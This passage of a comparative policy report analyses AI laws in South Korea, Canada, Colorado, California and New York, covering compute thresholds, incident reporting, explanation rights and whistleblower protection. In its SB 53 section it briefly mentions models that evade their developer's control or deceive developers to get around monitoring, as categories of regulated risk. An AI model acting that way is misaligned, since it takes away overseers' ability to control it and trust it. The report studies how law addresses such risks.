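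Several English accounts misread the threshold as a speed, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* does with the one in the American order. Lee and an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both define it as 10^26 operations "per second". The mistake is easy to make because "FLOPS" often does mean operations per second. Asia Business Daily correctly described the figure in the draft decree as a cumulative workload.

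A cluster of chips that performs 10^19 useful operations per second reaches the Article 32 threshold, a total of 10^26 operations, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the threshold were a rate, a computer would have to do that much work every second, and Article 32 would apply to nobody.

Even on the correct reading, it is unclear whether Article 32 applies to anyone yet. The ministry does not appear to have named any model, Korean or foreign, that meets all three conditions. The last two conditions are vague enough that the ministry could accept that a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP and still decide the duties don't apply.

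### The draft safety notice

Developers of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and handle safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The Act leaves the method to a ministry notice, which was still a draft in August 2026. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the draft in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026).

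The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets operators leave out computation that did not materially improve performance. A company that modifies someone else's AI takes on all of Article 32's duties if the modification is "substantial" and brings the AI within the article. The draft does not define "substantial".

BSA objects that this could put the whole burden on the company that knows least about the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 1.2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. If the other conditions hold, the second company must assess risks from training it had no part in, while the original developer has no such duty. In the EU, the burden would normally fall on the original developer, because the modification used only about 13% of the original compute, well below the one-third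 threshold there.

BSA wants the modifier to be responsible only for risks that its own changes create. That is fair to the modifier, but on its own it would mean that nobody has to assess the risks from the original training. Lowering the threshold would address this better because it would give the original developer duties of its own.

BSA also asks the ministry to state that Article 32 applies to models and not to the systems that contain them. The threshold is based on how a developer trained the model, so requiring a separate lifecycle assessment for each product built on that model would be strange.

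The draft requires an operator to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and to describe its initial response within 7 days of that report. Within 15 days of the same report, the operator must explain the cause, the extent of the damage and how it will prevent a recurrence.

BSA calls these deadlines too short and points to the EU, where companies generally have 15 days, but that limit is for high-risk systems. Developers of systemic-risk models must report "without undue delay", which could well mean sooner. BSA's objection to the final report deadline is stronger, since finding the cause of a failure in a large model may take more than two weeks. It also wants the deadlines to run only from when a company has confirmed an incident, which would give companies a reason to delay confirmation.

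The dispute over what counts as an incident matters more to individuals. The draft defines risk to include violations of fundamental rights, which in the Korean constitution range from equality to property. A discriminatory CV scorer built on a high-performance model might therefore produce a reportable incident. BSA would limit both "risk" and "incident" to concrete harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage. That would spare companies from reporting every wrong answer, but it would exclude almost all discrimination from the safety duties.

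### What the Act promises affected people

Under Article 3, people whom AI significantly affects should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. This resembles the EU's right to an explanation, but the article's official English title is "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The article sets no deadline for an explanation and no penalty for refusing one.

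Article 34 gives the principle some practical effect by requiring operators of high-impact AI to make and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, criteria and training data. Cooley describes this as a duty to provide a meaningful explanation. Shin & Kim describe it as a duty to have and follow an explanation plan, which is closer to the Act's wording. An applicant can benefit from a good plan but has no matching claim to enforce against the operator.

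The Act also gives her no right to contest the result or have a human reconsider it. Its human supervision duty concerns the system as a whole. As in Brazil, an older law provides rights that the AI law leaves out. Korea's data-protection law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said at the same seminar as Kang that the Act does too little about remedies and compensation.

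She could report a suspected breach to the ministry. But according to Asia Business Daily, the draft decree says the ministry may decline to investigate a complaint it considers to be made for personal gain. The provision is presumably aimed at malicious complaints, though a rejected applicant who wants the job also has a personal interest.

Article 35 requires operators to "make efforts" to assess a high-impact product's effect on fundamental rights before they offer it. Lee lists this assessment among companies' obligations, which is too strong, because a company that tries and does not finish has arguably complied. The Act encourages assessments by requiring government agencies to give priority to products that have had one. This was probably a compromise in a law meant mainly to promote the industry. The incentive could work for vendors that hope to sell to government agencies, but it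 gives vendors that sell only to private companies no reason to carry out an assessment.

Civil-society groups wanted the Act to go further. APC, a network of digital rights groups, published a critique objecting that the Act bans no practices and questioning how job seekers could recognise and challenge bias in recruitment AI. According to Lee, Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes. Human rights lawyers have complained that the Act does not protect people from impersonation or fraud. Lee gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image but would not forbid it. Korean criminal law does punish people who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them, but it is aimed at those people and not at the company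 whose model produced the image.

### Too weak or too blunt

According to IAPP's analysis, the ministry narrowed the law to cover as few companies as possible. It chose not to add any high-impact areas and set a compute threshold ten times the EU's. Fines are also low, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has suspended them for at least a year.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, argues that the Act's definitions are so broad that they cover ordinary tools. It also argues that labels and compute thresholds are too crude, and that the law should judge how companies' products perform instead of making companies report on their processes.

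These criticisms mostly concern different tracks, so they conflict less than they seem to. ITIF is largely right about labels, as the help desk's enquiries suggest, and even Lee, who wants tougher penalties, complains that the paperwork does little to make systems safer. The charge of weakness is more convincing for high-performance AI. The compute threshold may well be blunt, but it is hardly an excessive burden, because a model must also meet two other conditions and the ministry has apparently named no model under it. The high-impact track is both burdensome and weak, since it requires a lot of documentation from small vendors but may not cover a large bank that builds its own scoring model.

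The ministry has responded by keeping regulation to the minimum it considers necessary. It put promotion ahead of regulation when it wrote the decree, and it treats companies that meet similar duties under other laws as complying with this one, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. But *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the ministry rejected industry calls to suspend the duties themselves and promised only flexible enforcement. This addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about coverage, because light enforcement makes compliance cheaper but doesn't clarify whether the law applies to a given lender.

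### Amendments in 2026

The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. The government promulgated the changes on 20 January 2026, with some parts due to take effect later, on 21 July. They reorganised the national AI strategy committee, encouraged public bodies to adopt AI, and gave "AI-vulnerable" groups a say in policy. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) notes that a draft decree counted job seekers among these groups. Job seekers may therefore influence AI policy as a group, but an individual applicant still cannot demand to know why software rejected her. In October, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported that another amendment had passed, which requires publicly funded training data to go into a shared "AI Hub".

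Changes to the duties themselves are still under discussion. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would extend the high-impact list to AI that assigns work or manages staff, which would settle one of Kang's questions. Another would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. That power could cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, much as the European Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold.

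About fifty people from academia, industry and civil society have been reviewing the Act for the ministry since March. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still the right test and whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems. A smaller team began turning the group's ideas into draft articles in September, and the ministry planned to pursue reform in the last quarter of the year (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). Where the reviewers disagree sharply, the drafting team may write two or more versions of the same article. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend this Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

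## Canada's failed bill on high-impact systems and what followed it

Canada proposed duties for "high-impact" AI systems in June 2022, well before South Korea did, but never passed them. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law for businesses. The bill died in January 2025, and the current government does not plan to replace AIDA. In June 2026 it introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill instead. Each covers some of what a general-purpose model does, but neither requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

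### Duties without a list

Under the original AIDA, anyone who designed, developed, offered or ran an AI system had to work out whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether their precautions worked, and notify the minister of any material harm. Those who offered or ran the system also had to publish a plain-language description of it.

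The bill defined a high-impact system only as one that met criteria in regulations, which did not yet exist. The law firm Blakes noted at the time that the duties applied to "yet-to-be-defined" systems. In April 2023 members of Parliament approved the bill in principle without knowing whether it would cover uses such as CV screening or credit scoring. Korea's Act and Brazil's bill also let the authorities add uses later, but both list some uses in the text itself.

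AIDA gave affected people no rights of their own. A rejected applicant who wanted an explanation would have had to request it under the privacy part of C-27. AIDA exempted federal government institutions, and products controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

### Harm to an individual

AIDA recognised three kinds of harm to an individual: physical or psychological harm, damage to their property, and economic loss. The law firm BLG (2022) listed the same three in its summary of the original bill. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows them unchanged in its marked-up text, so the government's later amendments did not widen the definition.

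The word "individual" narrowed the bill's definition of harm. The bill used "person" for partnerships, trusts and other legal entities, so an individual was presumably a human being. If an AI system wrecked a power company's generators, the damage would not count as harm, although injuries to customers who lost their heating would. The definition would also exclude damage to a public forest, and fake news stories that changed the result of an election without injuring anyone or costing any individual money.

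The definition still covered mass death, because a pathogen that killed thousands of people would physically harm each of them. It mainly left out harm to institutions, companies, communities and public property.

Discrimination had its own term, "biased output", which meant output that treated an individual worse, without justification, on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as sex or race. A CV scorer that marked down women with career gaps could therefore fall under the Act even if no applicant could prove a financial loss. A scorer that rejected good candidates because of their font would be harder to bring under the Act, because missing out on a job would have to count as an "economic loss" even though the applicant never had the salary.

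The original bill also included a criminal offence that applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. A company would have committed it by offering a system that caused serious physical or psychological harm, if the company knew such harm was likely or was reckless about whether it was. The maximum fine was 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The offence could have covered a dangerous general-purpose model, but only after the model had caused such harm.

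### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, sent a parliamentary committee the text of his amendments. The accompanying guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explained the reasons for them. They listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment, including recruitment;
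- decisions about whether to provide services to someone, at what cost and in what order;
- identifying people from biometric data, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating online content and deciding how prominently to show it;
- health care and emergency services;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
- police work.

The cabinet could add, change or remove classes of high-impact systems by regulation. The classes clearly covered CV screening. Credit was not named, but a loan presumably counted as a service.

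The amendments also created separate duties for general-purpose systems, defined as those designed to be used or adapted for many fields and purposes, including ones not considered during development. These duties applied regardless of how much compute was used in training. Before first releasing such a system, the developer had to assess the adverse impacts of every reasonably foreseeable use, take measures against the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether those measures worked. It also had to include features for human oversight, describe the system's limitations and risks in plain language, and make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise AI-generated content. The EU had likewise added rules on general-purpose models to a law first designed around uses, but it limited its safety duties to the most capable models.

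A qualified third party would have had to check that the developer had met these requirements. The amendments did not require such a check for high-impact systems, though regulations could have added one. A small company's multipurpose chatbot would therefore have needed an outside check, while a system built for the police might not have.

The rule on modified systems was better than the EU's one-third compute threshold in one respect, because it would have covered dangerous changes however little compute they took. A changed system counted as new if its risks were different or its safeguards could be less effective, so training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would have triggered the full set of duties. But many routine updates also change a model's risks slightly, so a developer that released one every month might have needed an outside assessment every month.

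The bill would have required anyone running a general-purpose system to investigate if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that it had caused serious harm. If it had, they would have had to shut it down until they had improved the safeguards. They would also have had to report to an AI and Data Commissioner. The same requirements would have applied if the safeguards proved unable to prevent serious harm, which the department said would include near misses.

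The amendments did not fully match the department's reasons for them. The department justified the general-purpose duties partly by "societal-scale risks", such as disinformation and damage to democratic institutions. It listed content moderation as a high-impact use for similar reasons, while accepting that biased moderation might not immediately affect anyone's health or livelihood. But because the definition of harm stayed the same, developers would have had to reduce only the risks of individual harm and biased output, even though they had to assess "adverse impacts", an undefined and probably broader phrase. Only the duty to make AI content recognisable clearly addressed disinformation. Widening the definition of harm would have been a simple way to fix this.

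It is also unclear how far the general-purpose duties applied to a model on its own. AIDA defined an AI system as one that uses a model to make inferences, which would probably include a service offered through an API. A developer that only published a model's parameters for download might have argued that it was offering a model and not a system. The amendments included separate duties on data, bias and documentation for models, but only for those made available for use in high-impact systems.

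### Why the bill failed

The immediate cause of the bill's failure was Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the session. The bill had been before a House of Commons committee for more than twenty months. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the official record, lists 34 committee meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024. It never returned to the full House or reached the Senate.

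Much of the delay came from the bill leaving so much to regulations. Champagne told the committee that people had asked most consistently for more clarity, and his amendments provided some. But he sent them seventeen months after introducing the bill, when hearings had already begun, and they replaced most of AIDA's main duties. Even with the amendments, eight of the nine requirements for releasing a general-purpose system depended at least partly on regulations that nobody had written.

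The government's consultations also drew criticism. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* cites an analysis of public records by Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. He found that the government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups on C-27. These figures help to explain why rights groups distrusted the bill, though they don't prove that companies got the bill they wanted.

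Civil liberties groups raised concerns about fundamental rights. A report from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, proposed 19 amendments and suggested that the government consider withdrawing the bill. Other critics saw a conflict of interest in having the same department promote the AI industry and enforce the law. The government's amendments would have moved investigations from the minister to the Commissioner, who would still have worked in that department.

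Companies thought the bill was too strict. Technology lawyer Ariel Laver had heard from the industry that AIDA was potentially more restrictive than the EU's law (Mach, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*). That is a fair description of the bill's duties for general-purpose AI, which had no size threshold and required an outside assessment. It is less convincing for hiring tools, where the EU's duties are at least as heavy.

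Legislators elsewhere have passed AI laws despite similar complaints from both sides. But Canada's Liberal government lacked a majority in the House, and rewriting AIDA halfway through the process left it too little time to pass the bill.

### "AI for All"

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI in the next Liberal government, said in June 2025 that he did not want to "over-index" on regulation, but that C-27 was "not gone". By June 2026 he had promised not to reintroduce the bill's AI provisions, according to *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026).

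On 4 June 2026 the government published its national AI strategy, "AI for All". The law firm Miller Thomson reads it as confirming that the government is not considering a comprehensive AI law for now. One of the strategy's six pillars covers safety and includes privacy and online safety laws, watermarking and a "Canada Trusted AI" certification programme. The others cover AI literacy, adoption by businesses, computing infrastructure, support for Canadian companies and international partnerships.

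Mach also quotes Max Jarvie, another technology lawyer, who sees a deliberate "legislative gap" in how the strategy treats AI development. He thinks the government accepted the gap to keep Canada at the forefront of the technology and will deal with harms after they happen. Mach reports that, according to the strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, which makes the gap harder to defend.

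The previous government's voluntary code of conduct, which has provisions similar to AIDA's, remains in place. Osman counted about 46 signatories, including IBM and Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. She also describes two narrower bills, one against deepfakes in elections and another that makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

### Bill C-36 on privacy and automated decisions

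Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace most of the federal privacy law that has applied to businesses since 2001. The law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts it as the third attempt in six years. The bill expressly recognises privacy as a fundamental right, as Gowling WLG notes, but still relies mainly on consent. Miller Thomson says it also addresses when businesses may use personal information without consent, including for "legitimate interests".

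A company that trains a language model on web pages containing people's names, opinions and medical complaints can hardly ask everyone for consent, so under these rules it would need an exception. Calling privacy a fundamental right may encourage a regulator or court to read the exceptions narrowly, but it does not by itself determine whether such training is lawful.

The bill has no equivalent of AIDA, according to WeirFoulds, but it requires organisations to explain their automated decision systems to individuals. The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* adds that organisations must disclose their use of such systems, as they would have under C-27, although the threshold is worded differently.

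C-36 keeps the part of C-27 that may let a rejected job applicant get an explanation, but it has nothing like AIDA's duty to test a hiring tool and reduce its bias before sale, which might have prevented a biased rejection. Whether she can get an explanation may depend on where she applied, because the current federal privacy law covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. Unless C-36 goes further, an applicant rejected by a supermarket's software would have to rely on provincial law, which varies. AIDA would have regulated a vendor that sold the software across provincial borders, whichever employer bought it.

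Bill C-36 has made little progress. Parliament's record showed no second-reading debate over the summer (Parliament of Canada, 2026), and Rijo (2026) wrote in September, in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, that the bill's fate would depend on the autumn session. By early December, there was no sign that the House had passed it. Parliament Audit (2026), in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, does not expect it to take effect until about 2030.

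### Bill C-34 on chatbots

On 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also regulates AI chatbots. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a blog post by arcanistzed, sets out the main parts of the bill's definition of a chatbot service. Such a service is an AI system that communicates over the internet, is available on a public website or app, converses in natural language, can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and gives responses that are not fully predetermined. The post concludes that this definition probably covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI, but may miss a talking AI toy because the child uses a device rather than a website or app.

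According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, the bill would require operators of regulated chatbots to protect children, act responsibly and be transparent. A further duty to make certain content inaccessible would apply only to social media. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of their products communicating harmful content and have protocols for users in crisis over self-harm, suicide or violence.

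Many chatbots run on another company's model. *Who controls the chatbot?* (Mehta, 2026) indicates that, under the bill, the answer depends on how the service is built. If a start-up builds a companion app on a model it accesses through an API, the start-up might be the only company with duties, even though the model's developer did most of the training that shapes what the chatbot tells a distressed teenager.

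C-34 also repeats one of AIDA's main faults by leaving key decisions for later. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House heritage committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 such decisions, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that does not yet exist. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) explains that they include which platforms the bill covers and what design features those platforms must build to protect children. During the House debate, one member replied that settling every issue in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) calls implausible. Some flexibility is sensible for products that change every few months, but a bill can at least name the services it covers.

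C-34 is much closer to becoming law than C-36. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals now have a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, and much less of it has been about chatbots.

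### What the new bills cover of a general-purpose model

| Aspect of the model | C-27 with the 2023 amendments | C-34 and C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data used in training | Covered by its privacy part | Covered by C-36 |
| Decisions about people | Explanations, plus measures against bias before release | Explanations |
| Conversation with the public | Must disclose that it is AI if users could mistake it for a person; general-purpose duties | Duties on harmful content, children and users in crisis |
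| Dangerous capabilities | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks to individuals before release | No specific duty |

The last row shows the main gap. If someone asks a public chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it might reply with laboratory instructions in a neutral tone. C-34's categories of harmful content include content that incites violence and content involving terrorism or violent extremism, but these instructions may fit neither because they do not urge anyone to do anything. The crisis protocol might apply if the user mentions a plan to kill people, but a careful user would not mention it. The commission could perhaps read the duty to "act responsibly" more broadly, though a company would have good grounds to challenge that reading.

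C-34 would do even less about a model that a criminal uses through an API to find weaknesses in a hospital's network, because the model isn't acting as a public chatbot. If the attack disables equipment without touching patient records, C-36 probably doesn't apply to the model either. Because patients could be hurt, the amended AIDA would have required the model's developer to consider such misuse if it was reasonably foreseeable. But AIDA's duties would not have applied if someone stole the model during development, since they began only when a company put a system on the market or into use.

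Foreign companies develop nearly all of the most capable models and already have to test them under EU law. Canadians mostly use the same models, so a Canadian testing duty might add paperwork and little safety. This is a reasonable argument for the government's approach to dangerous capabilities, although the approach leaves Canada dependent on regulators it does not control. The argument does not work for a hiring tool that a Canadian vendor sells only in Canada, because no foreign regulator will check it for bias. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa quoted by Osman, said in June that the government had not yet explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves.

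## US state laws on automated decisions and on frontier models

Like Canada, the United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own. Colorado's law protects people when a company uses software to help make an important decision about them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead regulate developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use them. The EU, Brazil and South Korea combine these two approaches. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Colorado laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law is now much weaker than the version legislators first passed.

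### Colorado's 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), in May 2024. The law covers "consequential decisions", defined as those with a significant effect on whether, or on what terms, someone gets education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service. An AI system is high-risk if it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. Any output that helps with the decision and could change the result is a substantial factor, so an employer could not avoid the law by having a recruiter briefly check each applicant's score.

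Whether a system was high-risk depended on how a deployer used it, not on the purpose its developer had declared. This avoided the EU's difficulty with models that have no single intended use, at least for the deployer's duties. But the developer's main duty covered only "intended and contracted uses".

The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. It limited "algorithmic discrimination" to treatment or effects that were already unlawful. An employer using software to score CVs would have needed a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments. If the employer found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

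The rejected applicant would have had stronger rights than under the EU AI Act. The employer would have had to tell her in advance that it was using the system. After rejecting her, it would have had to give the main reasons, describe how much the system contributed to the decision, let her correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review if that was technically feasible.

### Postponement and replacement

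None of this has happened. The law was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 Polis signed a bill delaying it to 30 June 2026, according to a timeline by GLACIS (2026), a compliance company. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which were also evident in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision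 to delay its own AI law.

The repeal does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law has arguably been formally in force since 30 June. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he has said he would not do so while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), drops the term "high-risk". It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, for example by scoring or ranking people.

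| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for some small deployers | No |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons for it | Description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
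| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | As far as "commercially reasonable" |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

The applicant loses most from the change in the fourth row, because the employer no longer has to give its main reasons for rejecting her. She will learn that software scored her and that the score affected the decision. If the software misread her employment dates, she can have them corrected and ask for reconsideration, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself. A large recruiter will probably argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable, much as it could invoke Brazil's exception for disproportionate effort.

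The new law improves on the 2024 law by defining human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. This information may be impossible to supply for a language model, for the same reasons that Article 86 of the EU Act is difficult to satisfy.

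### How Colorado's law reaches a general-purpose model

Under the new law, a company that supplies just a component of a decision tool, such as a language model, counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted the component for this kind of use. Even then, it has no duties unless it actually knows that someone has built the component into such a tool. A company that sells API access to anyone therefore has no duties when an employer builds a tool on its model without its knowledge. But if it advertises the model for CV screening and signs a contract with a recruitment vendor, it probably has to supply documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations.

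An employer that builds its own scoring tool on the model is not a developer, because it uses the tool internally. It is still a deployer and must provide the notice, the explanation of the software's role and the review. Colorado's law avoids the gap in South Korea's Act, under which a bank that builds its own loan-screening tool might have no obligations.

A separate exclusion covers a general-purpose chatbot if its acceptable use policy forbids using its output in consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or "intended" it for them. An employer who ignores the policy and pastes CVs into the chatbot would lose the exclusion and have to comply, because the wording covers the intention of any "person", which presumably includes the employer. The chatbot's maker would still not have to provide documentation, because it did not offer the product for this use. The 2024 law was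 clearer on this case because it withdrew its chatbot exclusion whenever the chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

All these rules depend on a decision about a person in one of the listed areas, so neither version of Colorado's law imposes any duty on the developer of a model that helps someone make a weapon.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #63* calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

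California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier" models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

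California's compute threshold is the same as South Korea's, but California covers any foundation model that crosses it, without a further finding that the model is dangerous. The revenue test exempts some developers from the main duties. A start-up that had raised $10 billion from investors but sold almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

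### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

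- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the definition required more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity and doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage.

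Some of these limits are stricter than they look. If a model helps a thousand criminals steal $2 million each in separate frauds, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Under the phrase "no meaningful human oversight", a model that attacks a power grid on its own initiative fits the definition, but one that does most of the work while a human hacker directs each step may not. The weapons category has no such condition, which makes sense because the usual worry there is a person with bad intentions. The same worry seems to apply to cyberattacks.

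### Frameworks, incidents and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

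Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and say how much outsiders took part in them.

The law also covers models before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own frontier models internally, normally every three months. Brazil's bill mostly leaves out the pre-release stage, and Canada's amended AIDA would have left it out too.

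Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reportable incidents are:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
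- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can be reportable before anyone is hurt. If thieves copied a frontier model's parameters and nothing else happened, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category. This is a serious gap, because by the time someone dies the authorities can do little about the copy. The late amendments appear to have created it. According to another California State Assembly analysis, they narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm.

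The whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have only California's general whistleblower protections, even if they discover the problem. A developer may not stop covered employees from telling the authorities or suitable colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees if they win.

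### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, before California finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her earlier objection that the bill would put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

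The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced the December text with one modelled on California's SB 53. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The final law uses California's compute and revenue thresholds instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The cost test had some merit because it measured spending on the model itself, so it would have covered a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

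Several differences remain:

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services, for reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file disclosure statements every two years and pay towards the office's costs |
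| New rules without a new law | Very limited | Broad powers for the Department |
| Whistleblowers | Protections for safety staff | No separate section |

The rule-making power could matter most. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's financial regulator can add detail by itself and has long experience of supervising banks, but it is unclear whether it will hire people who understand AI models. The list of sections published by the New York State Senate has no counterpart to California's whistleblower provisions, though New York's general labour law gives employees some protection.

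### A rejected applicant and a dangerous model

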